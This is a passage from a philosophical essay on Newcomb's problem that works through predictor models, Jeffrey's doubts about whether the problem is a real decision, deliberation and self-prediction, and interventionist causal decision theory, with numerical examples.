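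Whether Death predicts acts or policies matters a great deal in Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, a policy has the same value under an action predictor as under a policy predictor if both fill the box equally often, because the payoff is the sum of an amount that depends on the forecast and an amount that depends on the act. The payoff in Death in Damascus depends entirely on whether the act matches the forecast, so the agent benefits if its act is independent of the forecast.

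Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, constructs a similar problem with any number of options. An agent chooses one of n opaque boxes. A predictor knows the probability the agent assigns to choosing each box, and puts the prize in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n. Such a box always exists because the probabilities add up to one. The agent therefore assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to missing the prize. If its estimates match its actual policy, a constant policy never wins the prize, while choosing all the boxes equally often wins it one time in n.

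### Agents that almost always do the same thing

An agent with a settled habit may still act out of character occasionally. With ε = 0.01, a habitual one-boxer takes one box with probability 0.99 and a habitual two-boxer does so with probability 0.01. Against a proportional predictor they expect

V(0.99) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

V(0.01) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990

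Because of the rare deviations, the one-boxer gets $9,990 less than a perfectly constant one-boxer, and the two-boxer gets $9,990 more than a perfectly constant two-boxer. Most of the difference between the two agents remains, and the habitual one-boxer is still $979,020 ahead.

| Predictor | Habitual one-boxer, p = 0.99 | Habitual two-boxer, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Action predictor with α = 0.99 | $980,210 | $20,790 |
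| Proportional predictor | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Threshold predictor | $1,000,010 | $990 |
| Strict predictor with δ = 0.01 | $1,000,010 | $990 |
| Strict predictor with δ = 0 | $10 | $990 |

The last row, where the two-boxer does better, shows how demanding zero tolerance is. A reader of *Cheating Omega* argued that nobody can one-box with probability 1, since there is always some chance of dying before deciding. If so, a predictor that requires certainty never fills the box, and everyone should take both. Another suggestion in the discussion was to require a 99.95 per cent probability of one-boxing, which would limit the gain from mixing to 50 cents. Nozick's rule is narrower than zero tolerance because it applies only to people who *consciously* randomise, not to a habitual one-boxer whose hand occasionally slips.

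A small ε also solves a technical problem for EDT, which compares acts using probabilities conditional on each act. The probability that the box is full given that the agent one-boxes is

P(full | one box) = P(full and one box) / P(one box)

For a perfectly constant two-boxer, the denominator is zero and the expression is undefined, so EDT assigns no value to one-boxing for this agent. Di Lavore and Román (2023) note in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* that conditional probabilities of this kind have a unique value only if the event they condition on has positive probability.

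Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) deal with this in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* by assuming that the agent's model of the world gives every available action a positive probability, even though the agent actually follows a deterministic policy. They acknowledge that this makes the model slightly wrong about the agent. Hoang thinks some uncertainty is realistic anyway, because a decision procedure might change after the agent inspects it but before it runs.

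The conditional value is defined for any positive ε, but its size depends on how the rare acts are related to the forecast. A habitual two-boxer might take only the opaque box on one occasion in a hundred. If an action predictor with α = 0.99 made the forecast, it foresaw this exception with probability 0.99, and one-boxing is worth $990,000. If a proportional predictor made it, the box is full with probability 0.01 whether or not the agent one-boxes this time, and one-boxing is worth $10,000. As ε shrinks, the first figure stays at $990,000 and the second falls towards zero.

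Against the proportional predictor, an agent that knows its own p expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes than from taking one, whatever p is. For the habitual one-boxer, the expected value is $990,000 if it takes one box and $991,000 if it takes both, and the weighted average is the $990,010 in the table. One-boxing is the worse act under this policy, even though the policy has a much higher expected value than usually two-boxing.

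### What the agent believes about the predictor

Agents don't usually know their own p. Hoang therefore separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides, so that the first can be uncertain about what the second will do. The proportional predictor estimates the probability ω that the agent will one-box and fills the box with that probability. Hoang assumes that the predictor starts with the same beliefs as the agent, updates them by Bayes' rule, and has all of the agent's data and possibly more.

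Let p be the agent's own estimate that it will one-box, strictly between 0 and 1, and let σ² be the variance of ω from the agent's point of view. The variance measures how far the agent expects the predictor's extra data to move ω away from p. If the agent learned ω it would adopt it as its own estimate, since the predictor knows everything it knows. It follows that

P(full | one box) = p + σ²/p

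P(full | both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

Taking one box is therefore evidence that the predictor's estimate was high. The difference between the two probabilities is σ²/[p(1 − p)], and one-boxing has the higher conditional value when this difference is at least K/M. Since p(1 − p) is the variance of the agent's choice, the difference is the share of the agent's uncertainty about that choice that it expects the predictor's extra data to remove.

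If the agent thinks the predictor knows no more than it does, σ² is zero and two-boxing is better whatever the prizes. If it thinks the predictor can predict its choice almost perfectly, the share is close to one and one-boxing is better. With the usual prizes, the share only has to reach 0.001 for one-boxing to be better. An agent that gives itself an even chance of one-boxing should take one box if it expects the predictor's estimate to have a standard deviation of at least 1.6 percentage points.

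For example, suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be the habitual one-boxer or the habitual two-boxer, and believes the predictor knows which. Then p = 0.5, σ² = 0.49² = 0.2401 and the share is 0.9604. Taking one box has a conditional value of $980,200, and taking both has a conditional value of $20,800. If the agent then learns that it is the habitual one-boxer, σ² drops to zero and taking both boxes becomes better by $1,000, even though its policy and the contents of the box haven't changed.

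Hoang's comparison uses conditional probabilities, as EDT does, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to accept it as advice. It also relies on the strong assumption that the predictor has all of the agent's data. Hoang expects a similar pattern when the agent and the predictor each know things the other doesn't, but does not prove it.

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, arrives at the same ratio of prizes from game theory. A superior being who wants to predict correctly either puts the million in the opaque box or leaves it empty. The agent doesn't see which, and chooses a strategy. It believes that, with probability b, the being can then observe this strategy and change the contents of the box. Weber keeps Nozick's rule, so a being that gets this second chance provides the million only if the agent is certain to one-box. If x is the amount the being put in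 the box at first, then

one-boxing is worth (1 − b)x + bM

two-boxing is worth (1 − b)x + K

The agent should one-box exactly when b is at least K/M, which is 0.001. Every mixed strategy is strictly worse than two-boxing because it forfeits the million at the second chance and some of the visible money. The being knows b, so it can work out what the agent will do and fill the box accordingly at the start, which makes its forecast always right. An agent with b = 0.002 gets the million, and one with b = 0.0005 gets $1,000.

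This calculation assumes that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. For other agents, Weber finds two thresholds for b, one if the box starts out empty and one if it starts out full. If utility is the square root of money, for example, the agent needs b to be at least 3.2 per cent in the first case but only about 0.05 per cent in the second. For an agent that likes risk, the order of the thresholds is reversed. When b is between them, the agent would take both boxes if the being started with a full box and one if it started with an empty one, so the being can't be sure of predicting correctly.

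Weber's b measures the agent's confidence that the contents of the box can still change in response to its strategy, not the predictor's accuracy. In the standard story, the contents are settled before the agent chooses, so b is zero and Weber's answer is to take both boxes. A causal decision theorist could accept Weber's threshold for any b, since a being that adjusts the box after observing the strategy makes its contents an effect of the choice. Weber shows how little doubt about the standard story is enough to make one-boxing rational on causal grounds. This result is useful, but it doesn't settle what an agent with no such doubt should do.

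### Ranking policies and changing them

All these calculations compare agents with different policies. A habitual one-boxer facing a proportional predictor expects $979,020 more than a habitual two-boxer, but it doesn't follow that the two-boxer can become a one-boxer. Sjölander ranks decision theories by the average utility that would result if a reformer imposed each one on a whole population. This ranking is informative whether or not any member of the population could have adopted the theory on their own.

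A reader of *Cheating Omega* objected to the quantum-coin strategy. Suppose an agent is considering whether to one-box with probability 0.8 or 0.9, and is equally likely to settle on either. Its overall probability of one-boxing is then already 0.85. The reader concluded that the agent can't choose the 0.9 policy, because it can't make itself any more likely to adopt that policy than it already is.

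Another participant replied that the relevant probability depends on what the predictor knows. A predictor that understands the agent's brain in detail but can't foresee how its coin will land would know whether the deliberation will end at 0.8 or at 0.9, and would respond to that figure instead of 0.85. The reply explains which p belongs in the formulas but leaves open whether an agent whose deliberation will end at 0.8 could have made it end at 0.9.

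## If the choice is already fixed, is there anything left to decide?

An agent's deliberation may be bound to end at a one-boxing probability of 0.8, whatever the agent does to raise it to 0.9. Some philosophers think everyone who faces Newcomb's problem is in this position, so a theory of rational choice has no decision to advise on. Richard Jeffrey developed this view furthest, which is surprising because his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* is the formal basis of EDT.

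### Jeffrey's late view

Jeffrey had earlier accepted Newcomb problems as real decisions, with two-boxing as the right answer, but he changed his mind near the end of his career. In the chapter *Decision* of a draft book, Jeffrey (1999) wrote that Newcomb problems seem "ill posed as decision problems". Fitelson (2005), reviewing Jeffrey's final book, *Subjective Probability*, reports that its last section renounces much of what he had said about the problem for years.

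His complaint is that the agent knows too much. In an ordinary decision, the agent knows how likely each outcome is given each act, and how much it values the outcomes. This information leaves open how likely the agent is to perform each act. In a Newcomb problem, Jeffrey says, the agent also knows how strongly the state of the world indicates the act, and the two kinds of information together fix the odds:

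P(one box) / P(both boxes) = [P(one box | full) / P(both boxes | full)] × [P(full | both boxes) / P(full | one box)]

Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.99 about each act, and 99 per cent of full boxes go to one-boxers. The odds of one-boxing to two-boxing are then 99 × 1/99 = 1, so the agent is equally likely to do either. If 99.9 per cent of full boxes go to one-boxers instead, the probability of one-boxing is about 0.91. In both cases the agent has a definite probability of one-boxing before it starts to deliberate.

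The formula needs both the probability of each prediction given an act and the probability of each act given a prediction, though, and Newcomb's problem usually supplies only one of these. An accuracy of 0.99 for each act is compatible with any p. Jeffrey grants that the formula determines nothing unless every value on its right-hand side is fixed, so his case depends more on a second argument about which probabilities stay constant while the agent deliberates.

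If an agent thinks an act promotes a result, it expects the probability of the result given the act to stay the same however inclined it becomes to perform the act. Jeffrey calls this constancy rigidity and thinks it fails in Newcomb problems. His main example comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1959 urged people to take seriously the idea that a gene inclines its carriers both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that smokers with the bad form of the gene continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2, while the figures for the good form are 0.5 and 0.01. A smoker who thinks she has the bad form with probability 0.3 will calculate a cancer risk of 0.093 if she continues and 0.025 if she quits, so quitting looks better. But if she becomes certain that she has the bad form, both figures rise to 0.2, and if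 she becomes certain that she has the good form, both fall to 0.01. In either case, quitting is no longer evidence about her health, so she may as well enjoy smoking.

On Jeffrey's reading, this smoker is trying to discover how her mind is already made up. Her gene sets the odds that she will continue at either nine to one or even, and she can't choose which. "There is no decision left for you to make", he tells her, although he also thinks she would be foolish to quit. He means that she should prefer to find herself continuing, as someone can prefer a sunny day tomorrow.

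For Newcomb's problem itself, Jeffrey imagines that the agent and the predictor each draw a ticket from the same urn, which contains tickets marked 1 and 2 in an unknown proportion. If the agent starts out thinking every proportion equally likely, the box is full with probability 2/3 given one-boxing and 1/3 given two-boxing, and one-boxing has the higher conditional value by $332,333. As the agent becomes surer of what the urn contains, its own draw gives it less evidence about the predictor's. When it is 99.9 per cent sure of what it will do, the gap between the two probabilities is 0.001 and the acts are equally good. Beyond that point two-boxing is better, even for an agent that is almost certain to one-box. The same gap determines the result of Hoang's comparison.

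Jeffrey notes an exception in which the urn is certain to contain only one kind of ticket. The two probabilities then stay at 1 and 0 throughout, and one-boxing is better up to the moment of choice. He finds it very hard to believe that this could really happen. But the probabilities also stay constant with any action predictor, because its accuracy for each act doesn't depend on p. An agent that expected the predictor's accuracy to stay at 0.99 throughout its deliberation would meet Jeffrey's own condition for treating one-boxing as promoting the million, so he would have no grounds to deny that the agent faces a decision. His argument is strongest against predictors that seem accurate to the agent only because it doesn't yet know what kind of agent it is.

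The smoker is also a more convincing example of someone who is trapped than the agent with the boxes. Jeffrey says that people who have repeatedly "quit" smoking will recognise her situation. He admits that taking either one box or two seems easy by comparison, which is why he finds Newcomb's problem strange. He likens it to Escher's staircase, where each step looks sound but the whole can't exist.

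Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, borrows the staircase and defends a "no-box" view, on which neither choice is right because the problem is incoherent. He describes it as a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against itself. To work out what the predictor did, the agent has to work out what it will decide, which is what it was trying to settle. Slezak rejects the usual explanation, that an earlier brain state causes both the forecast and the choice. He thinks the only relevant brain state is the decision itself, and that the story rules out looking for an ordinary mechanism.

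This argument assumes more than the story requires. The predictor in Slezak's own version is right 95 per cent of the time, and it could reach that accuracy by reading an earlier brain state. If an ordinary mechanism can satisfy all the stated conditions, they don't contradict each other. A causal decision theorist can also avoid the circle, because the case for taking both boxes doesn't depend on estimating what the predictor did.

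### Does reliable prediction make an act unfree?

According to a blunter argument, which doesn't use the agent's probabilities, an agent doesn't choose an act freely if someone can predict it better than chance however hard the agent tries to prove the predictor wrong. A friend who correctly predicts that you will get out of bed tomorrow has shown nothing about your freedom, because you weren't trying to prove her wrong. But suppose she bets you $100,000 that she can predict, a day ahead, which side of the bed you will get out on, and that she will be right more than three-quarters of the time for a month. If she wins, the argument would mean that you weren't free to choose the side. On this view, Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical only because people ask what to choose in a situation that excludes choice. An agent that is free should take both boxes, but if it isn't free, it can only hope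 that it is a one-boxer.

A version of the prisoner's dilemma extends the argument to groups. An algorithm that has observed people for years, and is known to be very accurate, groups cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors. The members of each group then cooperate or defect without talking to each other. If they all cooperate, each gets $100. If only some defect, the defectors get $200 each and the others get nothing. If they all defect, nobody gets anything. Defecting never pays less than cooperating, but members of cooperating groups leave with $100 each and members of defecting groups leave with nothing. A free person could behave like a cooperator for years and defect at the last minute, so the algorithm can supposedly be accurate only if people can't do this.

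The conclusion doesn't follow. The algorithm's record shows that people rarely change at the last minute, perhaps because most cooperators don't want $200 at everyone else's expense. Like the person who gets out of bed as predicted, they weren't trying to prove the forecast wrong. By the argument's own standard, the algorithm would have to stay accurate about people who were doing their best to fool it, and the story doesn't establish that it would. If one person in a group of ten cooperators defects, that person gets $200, the other nine get nothing, and the algorithm has been right about nine of the ten.

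Even a predictor that meets the strict standard may leave the agent with a choice. Suppose you toss a coin each night to decide which side of the bed to get out on, and your friend can foresee how it will land. She wins the bet about which side you'll use, but you could have used any other rule, and nothing stops you from getting out on either side, though you can't surprise her. Nozick's being that sees ahead in time would also meet the standard, even if the decisions it foresaw had no causes.

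People who defend the argument make an exception for a device that scans your brain a second before you move, because they think you have already decided by then. The exception is reasonable, but it means we can't conclude from accuracy alone that an act is unfree. We also have to know whether the predictor detected a decision, detected the causes of one, or relied on something that would have stopped the agent from acting differently.

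### Could the decision have come earlier?

Another proposal places the decision before the scan. It deals with a perfect predictor and relies on the general rule that once all of an agent's later acts are perfectly determined, the agent has no decisions left and should be treated as part of the environment. On this view, reaching for the boxes only carries out a decision the agent made the last time it thought about such problems before the predictor scanned its brain. Someone who has always professed one-boxing and then takes both boxes was never really a one-boxer, and the predictor will have seen this.

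The proposal looks attractive if the agent submits a program that will choose on its behalf. A competent programmer reads the code and fills the boxes according to what the program will do. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that the agent should submit a program that one-boxes. In a longer game, chance fills the boxes in some rounds, and the program receives a signal indicating which rounds those are. Both camps agree that it should take both boxes in those rounds and one box when the programmer filled them. Once the agent has handed over the code, asking what the program should choose seems pointless.

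The two camps agree because submitting the code causes the forecast, and CDT and EDT give the same advice when that is so, as they do about other ways of binding oneself in advance. The camps can still disagree about whether the program's later choice is rational, just as they do about people who have cultivated a disposition to one-box.

The general rule also eliminates too many decisions. The proposal requires the agent to be free until the scan and unfree afterwards, but a scan measures a brain without determining what it will do. If the agent's acts are determined just after the scan, they were presumably determined just before it too. In a deterministic world, everything is settled before the agent is born, so the rule eliminates the earlier decision and the writing of the program along with the later decision. The rule also doesn't apply when the predictor is right 99 per cent of the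 time and some of the agent's acts are undetermined, although CDT and EDT disagree in that case just as they do when the predictor is perfect.

### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies to Jeffrey that an agent's evidence about what it will do doesn't bind it while it is still deciding. Beliefs about one's own decisions are unusual because, under the right conditions, they make themselves true. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain Joyce's view of how this works. The agent begins with some confidence that it will decide on each act. When one act starts to look better, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on it. This confidence helps bring about the decision, so it is evidence for itself. Deliberation normally ends when the agent is certain of its decision.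 If the agent also believes that its decision will produce the act, it is then certain of the act too.

Joyce infers that a deliberating agent may "legitimately ignore any evidence" about what it is likely to do, and calls this the evidential autonomy thesis. The agent for which Jeffrey's formula gave even odds might deliberate and become 99.9 per cent sure that it will take both boxes, without having to conclude that it had misjudged itself. If it still expects the predictor to be right about each act with probability 0.99, the probability that it one-boxes given a full box drops from 0.99 to 0.09. The old figure may describe how agents have behaved so far, but this agent is free to depart from it.

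Joyce restricts this freedom to acts that the agent is deliberating about now and regards as depending only on its decision. A smoker who has resolved to quit ten times and relapsed each time can't regard quitting as depending only on her decision, so she should take her record seriously. Someone with two boxes within reach usually has no such history, so Joyce can be right about the boxes even if Jeffrey is right about the smoker.

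While deciding what to do, the philosophy student in the game show may set aside the statistics about people like her as evidence of what she will choose. She should still use them to judge what is in the box, and expect it to be empty.

Joyce assumes that deliberating agents can have probabilities for their own acts. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi denied this, and Levi summed up their position by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, Jeffrey's formula cannot be applied, because it requires the evidence to fix the agent's probability of one-boxing, and a deliberating agent has no such probability.

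One argument for their position starts from Frank Ramsey's 1926 proposal to measure a person's degrees of belief by the bets she would accept. Liu and Price show that this method fails for the acts she is currently choosing between. If you offer to sell her a ticket that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, the price she will pay indicates how likely she thinks rain is. But a ticket that pays $10 if she takes one box just adds $10 to the reward for one-boxing. Her response therefore can't show how likely she thought she was to take one box, though it may show what she wants. Gaifman's *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice* (1999) reaches similar limits on self-prediction from a principle that rules out cycles in choice, which is modelled on the restrictions that Russell and other logicians adopted to avoid paradoxes.

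Joyce replies that such probabilities are hard to measure but not incoherent. He accepts that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and he prevents it by calculating the expected utilities of acts without using the probabilities of those acts. Hájek rejects the crowding-out thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, arguing that it conflicts with standard commitments in epistemology and decision theory. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova concedes that some arguments for the thesis are bad but replies that Hájek misses its most plausible version and the best argument for it.

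Some of this dispute is about words, as Liu and Price argue in *Heart of DARCness* (2019) and again in their paper on Ramsey and Joyce. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, so for him forming an intention is a way of predicting. Ramsey and Levi reserve "belief" for states that respond to evidence in the usual way, so for them a prediction can come only after the intention. Both sides accept that while a person is making up her mind, earlier evidence about what she will do doesn't determine the outcome.

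Liu and Price don't think self-fulfilling beliefs are enough to explain why someone making a decision may ignore evidence about what she will choose. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever statement lands face up will be true, but that gives nobody a reason to ignore evidence about the result before the toss. Their explanation comes from the philosopher Richard Moran. Someone who wonders whether she believes it is raining normally thinks about the weather, and someone who wonders what she is going to do normally thinks about what there is reason to do. She learns what she will do by deciding, rather than by predicting it from her past behaviour.

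Their diagnosis fits Joyce and Levi well, but it doesn't bring one-boxers and two-boxers any closer to agreement. An agent that has stopped predicting itself can still ask how likely the million is given each act. Ramsey allowed for this, since he thought a person could have a degree of belief in a result given an act without having any definite degree of belief in the act. Defenders of CDT and EDT disagree about whether an agent should choose by these conditional probabilities, and they would still disagree if everyone used the word "belief" in the same way.

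### Does a determined procedure still choose?

An agent may believe that a fixed procedure determines its decision and that the predictor has already worked out the result. Compatibilists, who think determinism leaves room for real choice, reply that the agent still chooses by carrying out the procedure. Every working calculator shows 83 for 71 + 12, though the calculators don't communicate. Someone who does the sum in her head can predict what they will show, but her prediction doesn't cause it. The calculators and the prediction agree because they all depend on the sum. Similarly, a predictor may know what an agent will decide, but the agent still has to do the reasoning to reach that decision.

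A decision procedure compares alternatives, and its output depends on the comparison. If the visible box held $2,000,000, even a committed one-boxer would take both boxes, and a good predictor would have foreseen that. Critics answer that nobody asks whether a calculator *should* show 83 or 84, which is true, but a calculator doesn't compare alternatives.

*Decisions are not about changing the world*, a forum essay from 2018, draws a different lesson from determinism: making a decision means learning which possible world is the actual one. It compares people to passengers holding a steering wheel that isn't attached to anything. With a perfect predictor, there are only two worlds to learn about, one with a one-boxer who gets the million and one with a two-boxer who doesn't. A reader objected that real drivers use real steering wheels to steer, and that when a driverless car crashes, people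 want to know what it saw and decided. The reader was right, because an agent that learns what it will do by weighing reasons is also helping to cause the act, unlike someone who opens a letter to learn what it says.

This also undermines one argument for two-boxing when an agent is unsure whether its choice is determined. According to the argument, the agent should take both boxes because its conclusion doesn't matter if the choice is determined, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more if it isn't. But a determined agent that finds this convincing will take both boxes as a result, and a reliable predictor will have left the opaque box empty. Two-boxing may still be right on causal grounds, but this argument doesn't establish that.

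Compatibilists often add that an agent could defy a report of its own choice. A contrary agent takes both boxes if told it will take one, and takes one if told it will take both. A predictor can be reliable about such an agent only if the agent doesn't learn the forecast. Transparent boxes reveal the forecast, so the predictor fails there. But defiance is weak evidence of freedom, since a two-line program can output the opposite of whatever it receives. The example is more useful for explaining why an agent can't consult the forecast instead of deliberating, because any forecast announced to a contrary agent would be false.

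How much this helps depends on what "able to do otherwise" means. In a strong sense, an agent is able to do otherwise if it could have acted differently with the same past and the same laws of nature. In a weaker sense, it is able to do otherwise if it would have acted differently had it judged differently, and nothing would have stopped it. Determinism rules out only the strong ability. Prediction alone rules out neither, because a forecast can be right about an undetermined act. A lock on the visible box would remove both abilities, whether or not anyone had made a forecast.

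If "ought" requires the strong ability, determinism makes all advice pointless, whether it is about Newcomb's problem or about carrying an umbrella. To single out Newcomb's problem, a critic has to show that the agent lacks the weaker ability. Jeffrey makes a good case that a heavily addicted smoker lacks it, but neither his argument nor the argument from reliable prediction shows that someone facing two boxes lacks it too. For agents that believe in determinism, CDT has a separate technical problem of how to calculate the value of an act they won't perform.

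### Advice, evaluation and design

We can evaluate an agent even if it has no alternative. A habitual one-boxer would out-earn a habitual two-boxer by just as much if both were machines that nobody could alter, but that doesn't show that one-boxing is the rational act. Gibbard and Harper, who defended two-boxing, said that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded. Slezak objects that behaviour with such rewards must be rational. But the million goes to agents that the predictor expected to one-box. A two-boxer can agree that it is better to be such an agent and still deny that leaving the $1,000 behind puts the million in the box.

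A designer who chooses a program before the predictor reads it has an open choice in every sense that matters to CDT, because the choice of program affects the prediction. This designer needs to know the expected values of different policies. People who try to shape their own character before a scan are in a similar position but have less effective ways to do it, since saying "I commit to one-boxing" may not change anything the predictor detects.

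Advice to someone already standing in front of the boxes makes sense if hearing it could affect what they do, but the right advice may depend on whether the predictor took it into account. Suppose the predictor has scanned your brain and knows what you would do on your own, but knows nothing about anyone you might consult. You call two friends, a one-boxer and a two-boxer, and promise to do whatever they agree on. They can agree that you should take both boxes, because the forecast doesn't depend on anything they say. If the predictor had scanned their brains as well, it would have foreseen their advice, and they would disagree as they do about the standard Newcomb's problem.

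## Is a choice an intervention or a piece of evidence?

If you promise to do whatever two friends agree on, and the predictor has never examined the friends, then their agreement causes your act but had no influence on the forecast. In the study of causal graphs, such a cause is an intervention because it sets a variable independently of the variable's usual causes. Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that the dispute between CDT and EDT is largely about whether agents should evaluate their acts or the interventions that bring those acts about.

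On their view, both camps can follow the same norm of maximising conditional expected utility, the quantity V in EDT's formula. They disagree about what to condition on: defenders of EDT condition on the act, while causal decision theorists condition on an intervention, because they think one occurs whenever somebody decides. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern likes the proposal because it lets two-boxers accept the truism that people should choose whatever they expect to leave them best off, without having to dismiss Newcomb's problem as a case in which someone pays people to be irrational.

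### One graph and two calculations

The usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem starts with a prior state of the agent, which we can call its inclination. Arrows run from the inclination to both the act and the forecast, and from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box. As in Sjölander's diagram, no arrow joins the act and the forecast.

Suppose half of all agents are inclined to one-box and half to two-box, and our agent doesn't know which kind it is. The predictor reads inclinations without error and fills the box for every agent inclined to one-box. Agents follow their inclination 95% of the time and act against it the other 5%.

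If we condition on the act, an agent that takes one box is probably inclined to one-box, so the box is probably full:

P(full | one box) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

Similarly, P(full | both boxes) = 0.05. The values of the acts are

V(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 = $950,000

V(both boxes) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = $51,000

For the second calculation, we remove the arrow from the inclination to the act and leave the rest of the graph alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(A) for an act that comes about in this way. The act now carries no information about the inclination, so the probability of a full box stays at one half whichever act the agent performs:

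V(do(one box)) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $500,000

V(do(both boxes)) = 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $501,000

Wolpert and Benford's two-boxer assumed that the act was independent of the forecast. Here the independence follows from the main axiom of causal graphs, the causal Markov condition. Two variables must be independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or they have a common effect we have conditioned on. An intervention comes from outside the graph and affects only the act and the act's effects, so it must be independent of the forecast.

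It is less clear that the second calculation still uses EDT's norm. Stern says in *The Chances of Choices* that a probability given do(A) looks like a conditional probability but is not truly one. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that probabilities after an intervention can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

### Can the agent break the arrow?

The figures of $500,000 and $501,000 apply to acts that don't come from the agent's inclination. An agent whose policy is not freely chosen may never perform such an act. If everything it does comes from the inclination that the predictor read, or from slips it can't control, it can't break the causal arrow from inclination to act, so the second calculation doesn't apply to it. Only one in twenty of the agents that take both boxes finds the million, so an agent of this kind that takes both would be wrong to put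 its chance of finding the million at one half.

The agent may have another reason to take both boxes. Lewis's formula for U also gives $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both, because it uses the agent's unconditional probability of one half that the box is full. That calculation doesn't require removing an arrow. Glymour and Meek's version of CDT is therefore more vulnerable than Lewis's, since its case for two-boxing depends on the agent being able to act independently of its own prior state.

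Schwarz argues in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that a genuine choice need not be an intervention in the technical sense, even though we naturally think of an agent with a real choice as free to "intervene". A technical intervention requires a cause of the act that is independent of the other causes in the graph, and there may be no such cause. In the example above, the predictor is fallible because agents slip. Suppose instead that the inclination fully determines the act, and that the predictor misreads one inclination in twenty. Acts and box contents have the same joint probabilities as before, so both calculations give the same results, but now only the inclination influences the act.

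Schwarz thinks this agent still has a real choice. It lacks libertarian freedom, the power to act in ways that no earlier cause determines. But almost nobody believes that robots have that power, and robots still face decisions.

Adding slips to the story doesn't solve the problem. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles that sometimes cause it to take one box. The fluctuations are independent of the inclination, so they count as interventions in the technical sense. But the agent doesn't control them, and they don't respond to its beliefs or desires, so when it is deciding what to do, it has no reason to ask what it could expect if its muscles twitched.

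This objection seems right, so an agent can face a real decision without being entitled to use the second calculation. Spohn even argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that causal decision theorists can justify one-boxing if they include the causes of the act in their model.

### Agents that cannot intervene or are not sure

Glymour and Meek take no stand on whether agents should regard themselves as intervening. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* (2019) argues that their advice is incomplete because agents can fail to intervene in different ways and can be unsure whether they are intervening.

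Stern (2016) gives an earlier version of the argument in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*. He assumes a predictor that is right in every possible case, not just in every case so far. If something outside the graph could influence the act without influencing the forecast, the forecast would sometimes be wrong, so there can't be any such influence. The agent therefore can't intervene, and Stern concludes that it should one-box. He still thinks the agent has a decision to make, because it doesn't know the forecast and, as far as it knows, either act is possible.

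This argument doesn't require a perfect predictor. Suppose the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are pure chance, with no hidden cause. The agent can't change that probability, so Stern endorses the evidential values of $950,000 and $51,000. If the predictor instead fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily, its errors have a cause, but the agent doesn't control the air pressure and still can't intervene.

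Some ordinary decisions are clearly interventions. In Stern's example, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a Halloween zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but her choice of costume has nothing to do with her iron levels, so making her skin yellow isn't evidence that she will be tired.

An agent may also be unable to tell which situation it is in. Stern imagines 100 people facing Newcomb's problem, ten of whom have libertarian free will without knowing it. The predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, and free will causes all its errors. Each person should then be 10 per cent confident that her choice is an intervention. A natural rule is to calculate the value of each act with and without an intervention and average the results, weighted by this confidence. The predictor is always right about the 90 people without free will. If it fills the box for half of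 the other ten, whatever they go on to do, then

one-boxing is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 500,000 = $950,000

two-boxing is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 501,000 = $51,000

These are the same values that EDT gives for a predictor that is 95 per cent accurate. Under this rule, a person should take both boxes only if she is more than 99.9 per cent confident that she has free will. Stern introduced averaging as a first attempt, and he concludes in his 2019 paper that the most natural extension of Glymour and Meek's framework fails.

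A two-boxer who keeps the framework therefore has to ignore the possibility that she isn't intervening, however likely it is. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* describes a view that permits this. On this view, the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention. Someone facing the two boxes should be confident that she isn't intervening, but should choose as though she were. This advice is consistent but strange, because it is useful only if she is wrong about whether she is intervening.

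### What chances can a genuine choice have?

An agent's choice may be correlated with the forecast even if the agent is certain that it is intervening. The causal Markov condition applies to objective chances, and an agent can be uncertain what those chances are. Stern illustrates this with two meteorologists who agree that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai are independent. One gives each event a chance of 0.8, and the other gives each a chance of 0.4. If you think they are equally likely to be right, your probability of bad air in Shanghai is 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, you should think the first meteorologist is twice as likely to be right as the second, and your probability of bad air rises to 0.67. The two events are correlated in your beliefs even though you are certain that they have no causal connection.

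Schwarz shows that an intervention can also be spuriously correlated with an outcome. Suppose an agent is unsure whether an intervention and an outcome, such as cancer, both have a chance of 0.9 or both have a chance of 0.1. The outcome has a probability of 0.5 overall but 0.82 given the intervention. An agent that conditions on its intervention would act on that correlation, which Glymour and Meek's proposal was supposed to prevent.

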